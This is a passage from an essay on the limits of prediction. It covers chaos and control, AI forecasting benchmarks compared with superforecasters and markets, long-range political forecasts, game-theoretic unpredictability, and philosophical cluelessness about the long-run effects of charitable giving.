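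Most questions don't require fine detail. Coarse-graining means replacing that detail with averages, as engineers do when they describe the air in a tyre by its pressure and temperature. *The Structure of Opacity* compares such descriptions to a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. Similarly, you can't use pressure to predict which molecule will hit a certain patch of glass at noon.

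Leaving out detail can improve a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given every variable at every time step forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow ones at longer intervals. The networks given less detail had learned the average effect of the fast variables without copying their rapidly growing errors. Google DeepMind reports a similar result with its hurricane model, which uses a grid of 28 by 28 km, much coarser than specialists thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength.

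### Knowing in advance whether a shortcut exists

Before 1995, mathematicians generally assumed that finding the billionth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. Then Simon Plouffe, using a computer search, found a formula that gives distant digits directly in base 16. A superintelligence would presumably find many such formulas, but it couldn't always know beforehand whether one existed.

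This follows from a classic argument in computer science. Suppose a superintelligence had a test that could correctly predict whether any given program would ever print the word "yes". Someone could write a program that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about that program, so no perfect test can exist. Rice's theorem, which *The Structure of Opacity* cites, extends this to almost every question about what programs do.

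The theorem shows that no single method works for every program, but a clever mind may well get the right answer for every program anyone cares about. The essay concedes that the world might contain only the manageable cases, since such theorems don't prove otherwise.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes the stronger claim that no computable mind can work out its own prediction horizon in every possible environment. But the horizon of 11.9 bounces took one line of arithmetic, and weather forecasters measure theirs by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. The proof is only a sketch. Ganguly writes that the task "relates to" the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, but doesn't show how to turn one into the other. Even if the claim is true, it would rarely stop a superintelligence from judging how far to trust its forecasts.

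### Acting instead of forecasting

Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence becomes much less useful when nobody can make better predictions and plan around them. Good pinball players are a problem for this argument. They catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball bounces chaotically and can keep a game going for a very long time without predicting twelve bounces ahead.

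This is control, which means bringing about an outcome by acting and correcting. Suppose the ball is made of steel and a player can nudge it with a magnet under the table. To keep it on a chosen path, she must correct each error before it reaches 2 cm. How precisely she needs to see the ball depends on how often she can nudge it:

| Bounces between nudges | Precision needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm |
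| 3 | 0.16 mm |
| 6 | 0.0013 mm |
| 12 | Slightly less than the width of an atom |

If she can act at every bounce, ordinary eyesight is enough to keep the ball on course indefinitely, because she only has to predict as far as the next nudge. Similarly, fast controllers in experimental fusion reactors adjust magnets to hold a turbulent plasma in place, without having to calculate what the plasma would otherwise do a minute later.

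Instability can even help a controller, because a small push has a large effect. But to steer a hurricane with one small push, you would have to know what the push would do many days later, and chaos prevents that forecast. Repeated pushes would avoid this problem, but nobody has a way to push a hurricane hard enough. A saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones, is therefore too optimistic about the weather. Governments can more easily reduce hurricane damage, for example by ending insurance subsidies for houses on exposed beaches.

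Another reply to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out things humans have already done. Humans live in the same chaotic world as a superintelligence would, yet they have eradicated smallpox and flown to the Moon. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to our level only if we had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. AI recently gained an extra day of hurricane warning from mostly familiar data, which suggests that we haven't.

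Control also explains why Stockfish's victory over a human is easy to predict even though its moves aren't. Stockfish will find a good reply to whatever the human does. If Anyone Builds It makes the general point that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. Stockfish can win without having solved chess because its opponents haven't solved it either. The prediction depends on this gap in skill. It would be a poor bet against an equally strong program, or if Stockfish started without its queen and rooks.

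### How much long-range forecasts are worth

*Prediction*, a 2018 working paper by the economists Millner and Heyen that a journal published in 2021, uses a mathematical model to compare the value of short-range and long-range forecasts. In every period, a decision maker chooses a number and loses more the further it is from that period's best number, which keeps changing. Changing her choice adds to her losses, and one big change adds more than several small ones, so she has a reason to prepare early. In every period she receives new forecasts for all future periods.

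A company might decide each month how many ice-cream vans to run. In the model, its best choice is a weighted average of the number it already has and the numbers it expects to need in this and later months. If changing the fleet by a given number of vans costs as much as having that many too many or too few for a month, and the company values next month's money at 95% of this month's, the weights are 39% on the current fleet, 39% on this month's forecast, 14% on next month's and 5% on the month after. All later months together get about 3%.

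If changing the fleet costs three times as much, the company moves more slowly and looks further ahead, but everything beyond the third month still gets only about 7%. Millner and Heyen found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones even when change is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. Part of the reason is that the company will have a better forecast of each distant month once it is only a month away.

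How far ahead you need to predict therefore depends on how long you take to respond. If a coastal town needs 60 hours to evacuate, a reliable two-day hurricane forecast comes too late, but a three-day one comes in time. Extending the forecast to three weeks, even with perfect accuracy, would help much less than adding that third day, because the town doesn't have to decide until about three days before the storm.

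### When nobody can correct the course

Control requires a chance to correct mistakes, which some actions don't offer. Millner and Heyen make an exception for single decisions with a fixed delay before the outcome, such as a farmer's choice of crop. She can't swap her crop in July if the summer turns out dry, so a forecast for the next few days is little use when she plants. Their model also assumes that every choice can be reversed at some cost, which isn't true of draining a rare wetland or letting a language die out.

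Long delays cause trouble even when people can act many times. A pinball player who can nudge the ball only once in twelve bounces needs better than atomic precision, and if she has to wait for twenty, no practical measurement will be good enough. Carbon dioxide acts more slowly, but much of what people emit stays in the air for centuries, so a country that waits to see the full damage before changing its policy can't quickly undo that damage. Climate policy therefore needs long-range forecasts, but these are forecasts of averages, which are easier to predict.

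Feedback can also be missing altogether. Stockfish wins because it sees each reply before it chooses its next move. If it had to write down all its moves before the game began, a careful beginner could beat it. A superintelligence would have the same problem if it couldn't observe the world it was acting on, and a similar one if it could observe the world but couldn't tell which changes it had caused, as when a gift to a village school changes who meets and marries two hundred years later.

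## Forecasts of politics and economics, from months to decades

Meteorologists can estimate the prediction horizon of the weather by running a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states. Nobody has a model that good of a country or can rerun a real country's history, so people have to judge how predictable elections, wars and recessions are from the records of past forecasts. There are now good records of forecasts made a few months ahead, but very few of forecasts made decades ahead.

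### The Brier score and its ceiling

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Even an ideal forecaster can't expect to score 0. Suppose that, given all the evidence anyone could obtain, a government has a 70% chance of lasting until the end of the year. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it lasts and 0.49 if it falls, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other answer does better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the general rule. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

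(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Better judgement can reduce the first part to zero, but the second part depends only on the event, so it limits how well any forecaster can score. Overconfidence also worsens the score. In the example, saying 90% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

Nobody knows in advance how accurate forecasts can be, because nobody can look up q. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 governments a 70% chance of lasting the year, and 70 of them do. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, which may be the best possible. But perhaps a close study of each cabinet would have shown that 75 of the governments had a 90% chance and the other 25 had a 10% chance. On average, 70 would still survive, but a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would score 0.09. The first forecaster's record would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether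 a better score was possible.

A good record therefore shows that at least that much accuracy is possible, but it doesn't rule out better forecasts. People learn that greater accuracy was possible only when somebody beats the best forecaster, and even then the improvement may be hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 over a prediction market, and roughly four times as many for an edge of 0.01.

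### How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified as unusually accurate in large forecasting tournaments. In 2024, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every AI system. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead at 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

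AI probably matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives AI systems 500 new questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events such as elections. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic indicators and armed conflicts. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It is the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

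Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, and teams do better. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company adds that the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

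The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI with current human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

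Markets are harder to beat than superforecasters, and ForecastBench gives its participants the market price along with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates what someone would score by submitting that price as their forecast. Copying scores about 71% on an index where Epoch AI puts an uninformed guess at 50% and perfection at 100%. Superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi's system 76.6%. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, both lower than the score for copying.

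Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, and each result looks significant on its own. But with 527 entries, a few should look better than the market by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat the market.

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater had earlier reported that their system matched superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research a question independently, and a supervisor agent runs further searches to resolve their disagreements. Because language models tend to hedge, a final statistical step pushes the answer away from 50%. The researchers also built a harder test from 322 questions on busy prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, each asked on five dates. On this test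 the system did worse than the market price, but an average of the two did better than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect.

Most of these questions were about events that had already happened, so the researchers had to hide later news from the system. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results still revealed some of it, which is probably too little to explain the scores.

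*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) is more pessimistic. It finds that leading models barely beat the base rate, which is the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions whose answer turned out to be yes. The study tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the newer Claude models did no better than the older ones. But the result mostly shows how little anyone can predict from memory, because the models saw only the question and couldn't search for news. Some of them were also more than a year old when the study came out in September.

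| Forecaster | Questions | Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 498 from ForecastBench | 0.108 | Superforecasters: 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster | 1,610 from busy prediction markets | 0.126 | Market price: 0.111 |
| Four Claude models, no search | Up to 1,502 from Polymarket | 0.183 to 0.192 | Base rate: 0.216 |

(Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some sets of questions are harder than others.)

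AI has reached the level of the best human forecasters, which has two possible explanations. People may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted, in which case AI will stay near their level. Or AI may be on its way past them, as it was in chess when computers first matched grandmasters. The Metaculus bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year, and it is too early to tell whether they will stop there. The Bridgewater result is some evidence for the second explanation, because it shows that forecasts can be more accurate than the market price.

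### Questions that begin with "if"

A government choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that it is unclear how well they do on conditional questions like these. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually.

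Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters usually throw out the government when the economy is bad, and a bad economy usually lasts for a while. A forecaster would then be right to say that a recession next year is more likely if the opposition wins, but that doesn't mean an opposition victory would cause a recession.

One remedy is to make separate forecasts for every combination of the other relevant factors, such as whether the economy is already shrinking, and then change only the winner of the election. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but take an AI little effort. But somebody still has to choose the right factors, and nobody can check the answer, because only one party wins. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one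 thing and see what happens. A superintelligence could practise on such games endlessly, but that would help it forecast real elections only as far as the game resembles real politics.

### Forecasts over decades

ForecastBench began in 2024, so its scores cover two years at most. For longer periods, researchers must rely on forecasts that people made long ago. The foundation Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts, so Luke Muehlhauser looked for records of these older ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is difficult to learn much from those records.

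Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 gave the number of cities that would have over a million people in 2000, and researchers who looked for the true number had to guess it from figures for other years. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90%.

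Even when a forecast came true, there was usually no simple rule to compare it with, so nobody can say whether it was difficult. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because in most projects nobody planned to check the results. We can learn almost nothing from these faults in the records about whether long-range forecasting is possible.

Muehlhauser thought that Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, and that some of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts could soon be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions.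 The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well, though they spent only about a minute on each country. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters, who were also well educated. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists clearly beat a rule that gave every country the same probability, even though the researchers set that probability with hindsight. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%.

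Border changes were harder to predict. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful, though both groups beat the hindsight rule. As forecasts got longer, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

The study didn't test fast-changing variables over these periods. In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of one to five years, specialists struggled to beat simple base rates for changes of leader or policy and for economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues call it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead. So the best evidence for long-range skill comes from topics the researchers selected for being predictable, in what they describe as a placid period of history. This evidence still refutes the claim that long-range political forecasting is always useless.

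The same study shows how slowly people learn from forecasts of rare events. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No such attack happened. That outcome had a probability of 0.89 under the specialists' figure and 0.82 under the others'. By Bayes' rule, someone who first thought the two figures equally likely to be correct should now give the specialists' figure a probability of 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.82) ≈ 52%, only about two percentage points more than 25 years earlier. A superintelligence that used only this outcome would also arrive at 52%, though it might find better evidence elsewhere, for instance in the details of past close calls.

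### How much room is left above human skill?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. The results so far are consistent with their prediction, since AI has matched the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly overtaken them.

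Other sceptics stress the length of the forecast. The further away an event is, the more skill it takes to predict it better than a rule of thumb would, and beyond the prediction horizon no amount of skill helps. On this view, superhuman intelligence is most useful for tasks with quick results, such as engineering, and adds little to a national strategy. Some cite as evidence the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for military service, on which chief executives and politicians scored lower on average than doctors and lawyers.

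The Swedish data are weak evidence. Voters and company boards choose leaders partly for charm, stamina and connections, so the average leader could have an unremarkable test score even if intelligence helps a great deal. The data also don't cover minds far outside the human range. The argument about time is stronger, but it applies only to the part of the future that behaves like noise. Some trends, such as a country's population growth or the cost of a technology, continue for decades, and someone who understands what drives them can make better forecasts than the historical average provides.

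In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala identifies two main abilities behind human expertise, recognising patterns and simulating events in the mind. He thinks AI could improve on people at both, and he concludes that it could become substantially more capable despite real limits on prediction. Differences between human forecasters partly support him. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This shows that it is possible to do better than ordinary forecasters, but not that there is as much room for improvement above the superforecasters.

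Shulman also expects large gains, but he concedes that independent historical cases are scarce, and for whole economies the shortage is severe. The United States had only twelve recessions between 1946 and 2020. If a warning sign had appeared before nine of them, standard statistical methods would give a range of about 43% to 95% for the share of recessions it precedes in general. Adding other countries helps less than it seems to, because the 2008 crisis hit dozens of them at once and is closer to one independent case than to dozens.

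A superintelligence could partly get around this shortage by studying millions of smaller events, such as bankruptcies and families cutting their spending, and working out how they add up to a recession. Physicists use the same approach when they predict the behaviour of a gas they have never tested from the behaviour of its molecules. But people in a panic influence each other far more than molecules do, and there are only a few panics to learn from.

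A small edge in prediction can be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. A trader who has a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent even-money bets of $1 makes $400 on average and is almost certain to come out ahead. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), which argues that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at planning, accepts that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading. The same edge helps very little with a single decision, such as whether to go to war. Superintelligent advisers might therefore make their owners very rich without settling most arguments about foreign policy.

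### Opponents who don't want to be predicted

Politicians, generals and traders often benefit when a rival misjudges them. Game theorists study this with a game called matching pennies. Two players, Rosa and Sam, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Rosa wins £1 from Sam. Otherwise, Sam wins £1 from Rosa.

If Sam shows heads 60% of the time, Rosa can show heads every time and win an average of £0.60 − £0.40 = £0.20 per round. But if Sam tosses his coin and shows whatever comes up, Rosa can't win more than zero on average, even if she is a superintelligence, as long as she can't see or work out the toss. Her best forecast of Sam's next move is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is no better than the forecast of someone who knows nothing about him.

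In matching pennies, one player tries to guess whether the other has chosen heads or tails. A person who made up his choices instead of flipping a coin would lose to a superintelligence, because people are bad at making up random sequences. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that beat human players at this game slightly more often than not by spotting their habits. A superintelligence would find many more habits in a president's speeches or a central bank's decisions, but the people it was trying to predict could protect themselves by acting randomly or by using AI to find their own habits first.

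The game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, two perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other. In Foster and Young's version of matching pennies, each player's winnings differ from £1 by a small amount that the other doesn't know. A rational player always makes the best choice given their forecast of the other player.

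Because of the small secret differences, Rosa is indifferent between heads and tails only at one exact forecast, say a 50.3% chance that Sam shows heads. At any other forecast, one choice is better for her. Sam doesn't know her exact figure, so he can't keep her indifferent, and she can't keep him indifferent either. Now suppose both forecast well. If Rosa is going to show heads, Sam foresees this and shows tails. Rosa foresees that and shows tails instead, which contradicts the assumption that she would show heads. Assuming she would show tails leads to the same kind of contradiction, so their forecasts can't both stay accurate. Foster and Young showed that whatever method the players use to learn, some forecasts will be badly wrong a fixed share of the time.

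This limit holds for superintelligences too, because the proof already assumes perfect reasoning. But it applies only to opponents who must predict each other from past moves alone, whereas a real government can also use spies, leaked documents and its knowledge of what a rival wants. The proof also requires players who always choose the exact best option. In 2003 the same two authors described slightly less than perfect players who spend most of their time close to equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing strategy. In matching pennies, however, equilibrium means that each player correctly expects the other to be random, so neither can expect to come out ahead.

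In much of politics, people want to be predictable. Drivers keep to one side of the road, allies sign treaties, and central banks announce their plans so that firms can prepare. More intelligence should make such behaviour easier to forecast. Forecasts will stay difficult where interests conflict and both sides are about equally intelligent, such as two parties that each have a superintelligent campaign manager. Alur and colleagues note that in competitive settings such as financial markets, widely available AI forecasters may make later prediction harder. A country with the only superintelligence could predict its rivals easily, but it would lose much of that advantage once they had one too.

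### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt long-range forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover later, because someone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and he applied the argument to calculating machines as well as people.

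The argument is strongest for predictions of what a discovery will contain. In 1900 no forecaster could have described how a nuclear reactor works without first working out much of nuclear physics. But people who don't know the solution to a problem can still predict that somebody will solve it, and estimate when. Popper also allowed for forecasts of what will happen under given conditions, such as the effect of a tax on prices.

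The argument also concerns forecasters who predict their own knowledge. A teacher can easily predict that her pupils will learn long division next year. A superintelligence might likewise predict which discoveries human scientists were about to make, because it had already made them. It couldn't predict its own discoveries this way, or those of an equally capable rival. If machines came to make most of the important discoveries, they would be about as unable to predict future knowledge as Popper thought we are. The decades ahead might even become harder to predict, because each would bring more new knowledge.

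AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, so this miss alone would prove little. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of a real weakness, though forecasters may be able to correct it.

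### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. Suppose a swimming pool publishes a forecast of visitors every morning. If it forecast no visitors, 500 people would come, and one fewer would come for every two visitors forecast. If it forecasts 400, only 500 − 200 = 300 people come. But if it forecasts 333, about 333 come, so the forecast is right even though everyone has read it.

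In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a figure exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast and stay within limits. If reactions are abrupt, there may be no such figure for even a superintelligence to find. For example, if all 500 people come when the forecast is below 300 and stay home otherwise, every number the pool could publish would be wrong.

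Sometimes more than one forecast would also come true if published. If a trusted adviser says that a bank has a 1% chance of failing this week, customers leave their money in and the bank almost certainly survives. If the adviser says 99%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the bank almost certainly fails. Either forecast would be accurate, so the adviser can't use accuracy to choose between them. The more people trust a superintelligence, the more often it will be choosing between outcomes in this way when it makes a forecast.

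Warnings cause the opposite problem. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance of famine in some region, foreign governments send grain, and there is no famine. The AI's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.8² = 0.64, while a rival that carelessly gave 10% scores 0.01. The AI could instead forecast what would happen if no grain arrived. The governments need that forecast, but nobody can check it once they have sent the grain.

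## Giving to charity: the unknown long-run effects of one act

A donor, like the governments that sent grain, can never see what would have happened if she had chosen differently, but experiments can help her estimate the near-term effects of her gift. Suppose she pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping families from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In randomised trials, fewer young children died in the areas that got such nets. The philosopher Mogensen (2019) reports in *Maximal cluelessness* that the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity, could buy and hand out a net for about $4.50. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, put the average cost of saving the life of a child under five at about $4,500.

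No trial of bed nets tracks their effects over the next five hundred years. A girl who survives because of a net may have thousands of descendants, and one of them might invent a vaccine or start a war. These later effects are probably far larger than the benefit to the girl, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no justified view about which of two acts has the better total consequences.

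### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), he started from acts that affect who will exist. Saving a life is one of these, and its later effects can be horrifying. Mogensen retells a story from Max Tremmel, a German priest, whose predecessor as music director of Passau cathedral said he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

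If the story is true, a brave and kind act contributed to millions of deaths. So did every earlier act that helped to put the rescuer beside the river that day. Lenman argued that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of an act's total effects, so a consequentialist has almost no idea which acts are right. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare applies this reasoning to the Holocaust, which also changed who came to exist afterwards. On this argument, consequentialists can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it, and since we obviously can tell, consequentialism must be false.

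People who reject consequentialism don't escape the problem entirely. As Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

### Effects that cancel out and effects that don't

Greaves thinks the effects of even a trivial act keep spreading, although earlier philosophers had suggested that they fade like ripples on a pond. If she helps an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point on their way home at a different time. They delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so a different child grows up, meets different people and has different children. The number of people affected grows with each generation, much as small errors grow on the pinball table.

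The many good and bad effects of an act cancel out only partly, not fully as has been suggested. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. The average total is zero, but a typical total is about 80 units above or below zero. With a million effects, the typical distance from zero is about 800 units.

Greaves therefore accepts that we can't know which act will turn out better. She denies that this matters for helping the old lady, because we should choose by expected value. Helping her could lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. These possibilities change the expected value of both options by the same amount, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit.

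This argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which we should give two possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejected the principle, and a careless version gives contradictory answers. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you list ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since doctors use something like it when they interpret medical trials. She thinks it clearly applies to pairs of mirror-image stories.

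Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is donating bed nets. If more children survive, the population may grow, or parents may have fewer children because they no longer fear losing them. A larger population may exhaust land and water, but it may also produce more inventors. Nets from foreign donors could also weaken a government's efforts to provide its own health care.

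These reasons are not symmetrical, because the case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few. Both cases are inconclusive, but that doesn't justify giving each conclusion a probability of exactly 50%.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves wonders whether the problem is as bad as it feels. People choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also have strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, but most choose without feeling paralysed.

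### A chance between 40% and 60%

One way to describe complex cluelessness is with an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range of probabilities because no single number is justified. Suppose the near benefit of a donation is worth +1. Its long-run effect is either +1,000 or −1,000, and p is the chance that it is good. The expected value of giving, compared with not giving, is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999

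| Chance that the long-run effect is good | Expected value of giving |
|---|---|
| 40% | −199 |
| 49.95% | 0 |
| 50% | +1 |
| 51% | +21 |
| 53% | +61 |
| 60% | +201 |

In simple cluelessness, the chance that the long-run effects are good is exactly 50%, so giving has an expected value of +1 and the donor should give. If she can justify only a range from 40% to 60%, the expected value could be anything from −199 to +201, and she can't say whether it is positive. The near benefit, which researchers have measured carefully, changes the answer only if the chance lies between 49.95% and 50%.

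Adding 5 units to the donation's near benefit would change the range to −194 to +206, which still leaves the choice open. If the two options were exactly equal, a small bonus like this would settle the choice.

Now suppose better evidence narrows the chance to between 51% and 53%. The expected value then lies between +21 and +61, so every probability in the range favours giving. That settles the choice, even though the chance that the long-run effect will be terrible is still 47% to 49%. Even a range of 50% to 60% would have settled it. But narrowing the range doesn't always help. A range of 49% to 51% would put the expected value between −19 and +21, so she still wouldn't know whether to give.

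### Bed nets or a day as Batman's helper

Mogensen applies this reasoning to a choice that looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. After finishing treatment for leukaemia, one boy, Miles Scott, spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick while thousands of people cheered. The philosopher Peter Singer finds such stories touching but argues that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Singer is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use time and money to do as much good as possible.

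Mogensen replies that saving a life is better only if the indirect effects don't outweigh the difference in direct benefits, and these effects could be enormous. He cites a calculation by Bostrom, who conservatively assumes that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. By the same arithmetic, a donation that saves one child and raises the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁶ does no good on balance. Nobody can show that donating to provide bed nets or grant wishes doesn't raise the risk by that much.

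Mogensen then uses the maximality rule to reach a decision. Under this rule, a donor should prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in her range. He thinks some reasonable probabilities favour the wish, so a donor who cares only about the total good need not prefer the nets, though she need not prefer the wish either.

He admits that he can't prove the range is wide enough for this, and that the argument rests partly on intuition. He also suspects that the usual advice to buy nets is correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports the advice, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate how uncertain we are.

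Other rules give different answers. A donor who judges each option by its worst expected value would compare −199 for giving with 0 for keeping her money, and would keep it. Mogensen considers this rule far too pessimistic. The donor could instead use the midpoint of her range, which is 50% in the example. Giving then has an expected value of +1, so she should give. If she raised the top of her range from 60% to 62%, the midpoint would rise to 51% and the expected value to +21, so this rule depends heavily on exactly where a vague range ends.

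### The demand for one best estimate

Many Bayesians reject the range. They think a rational person should give every claim a single probability, even one she is very unsure about. If her best estimate is 50.5%, giving is worth +11 and she should give. Greaves says this may be the right answer.

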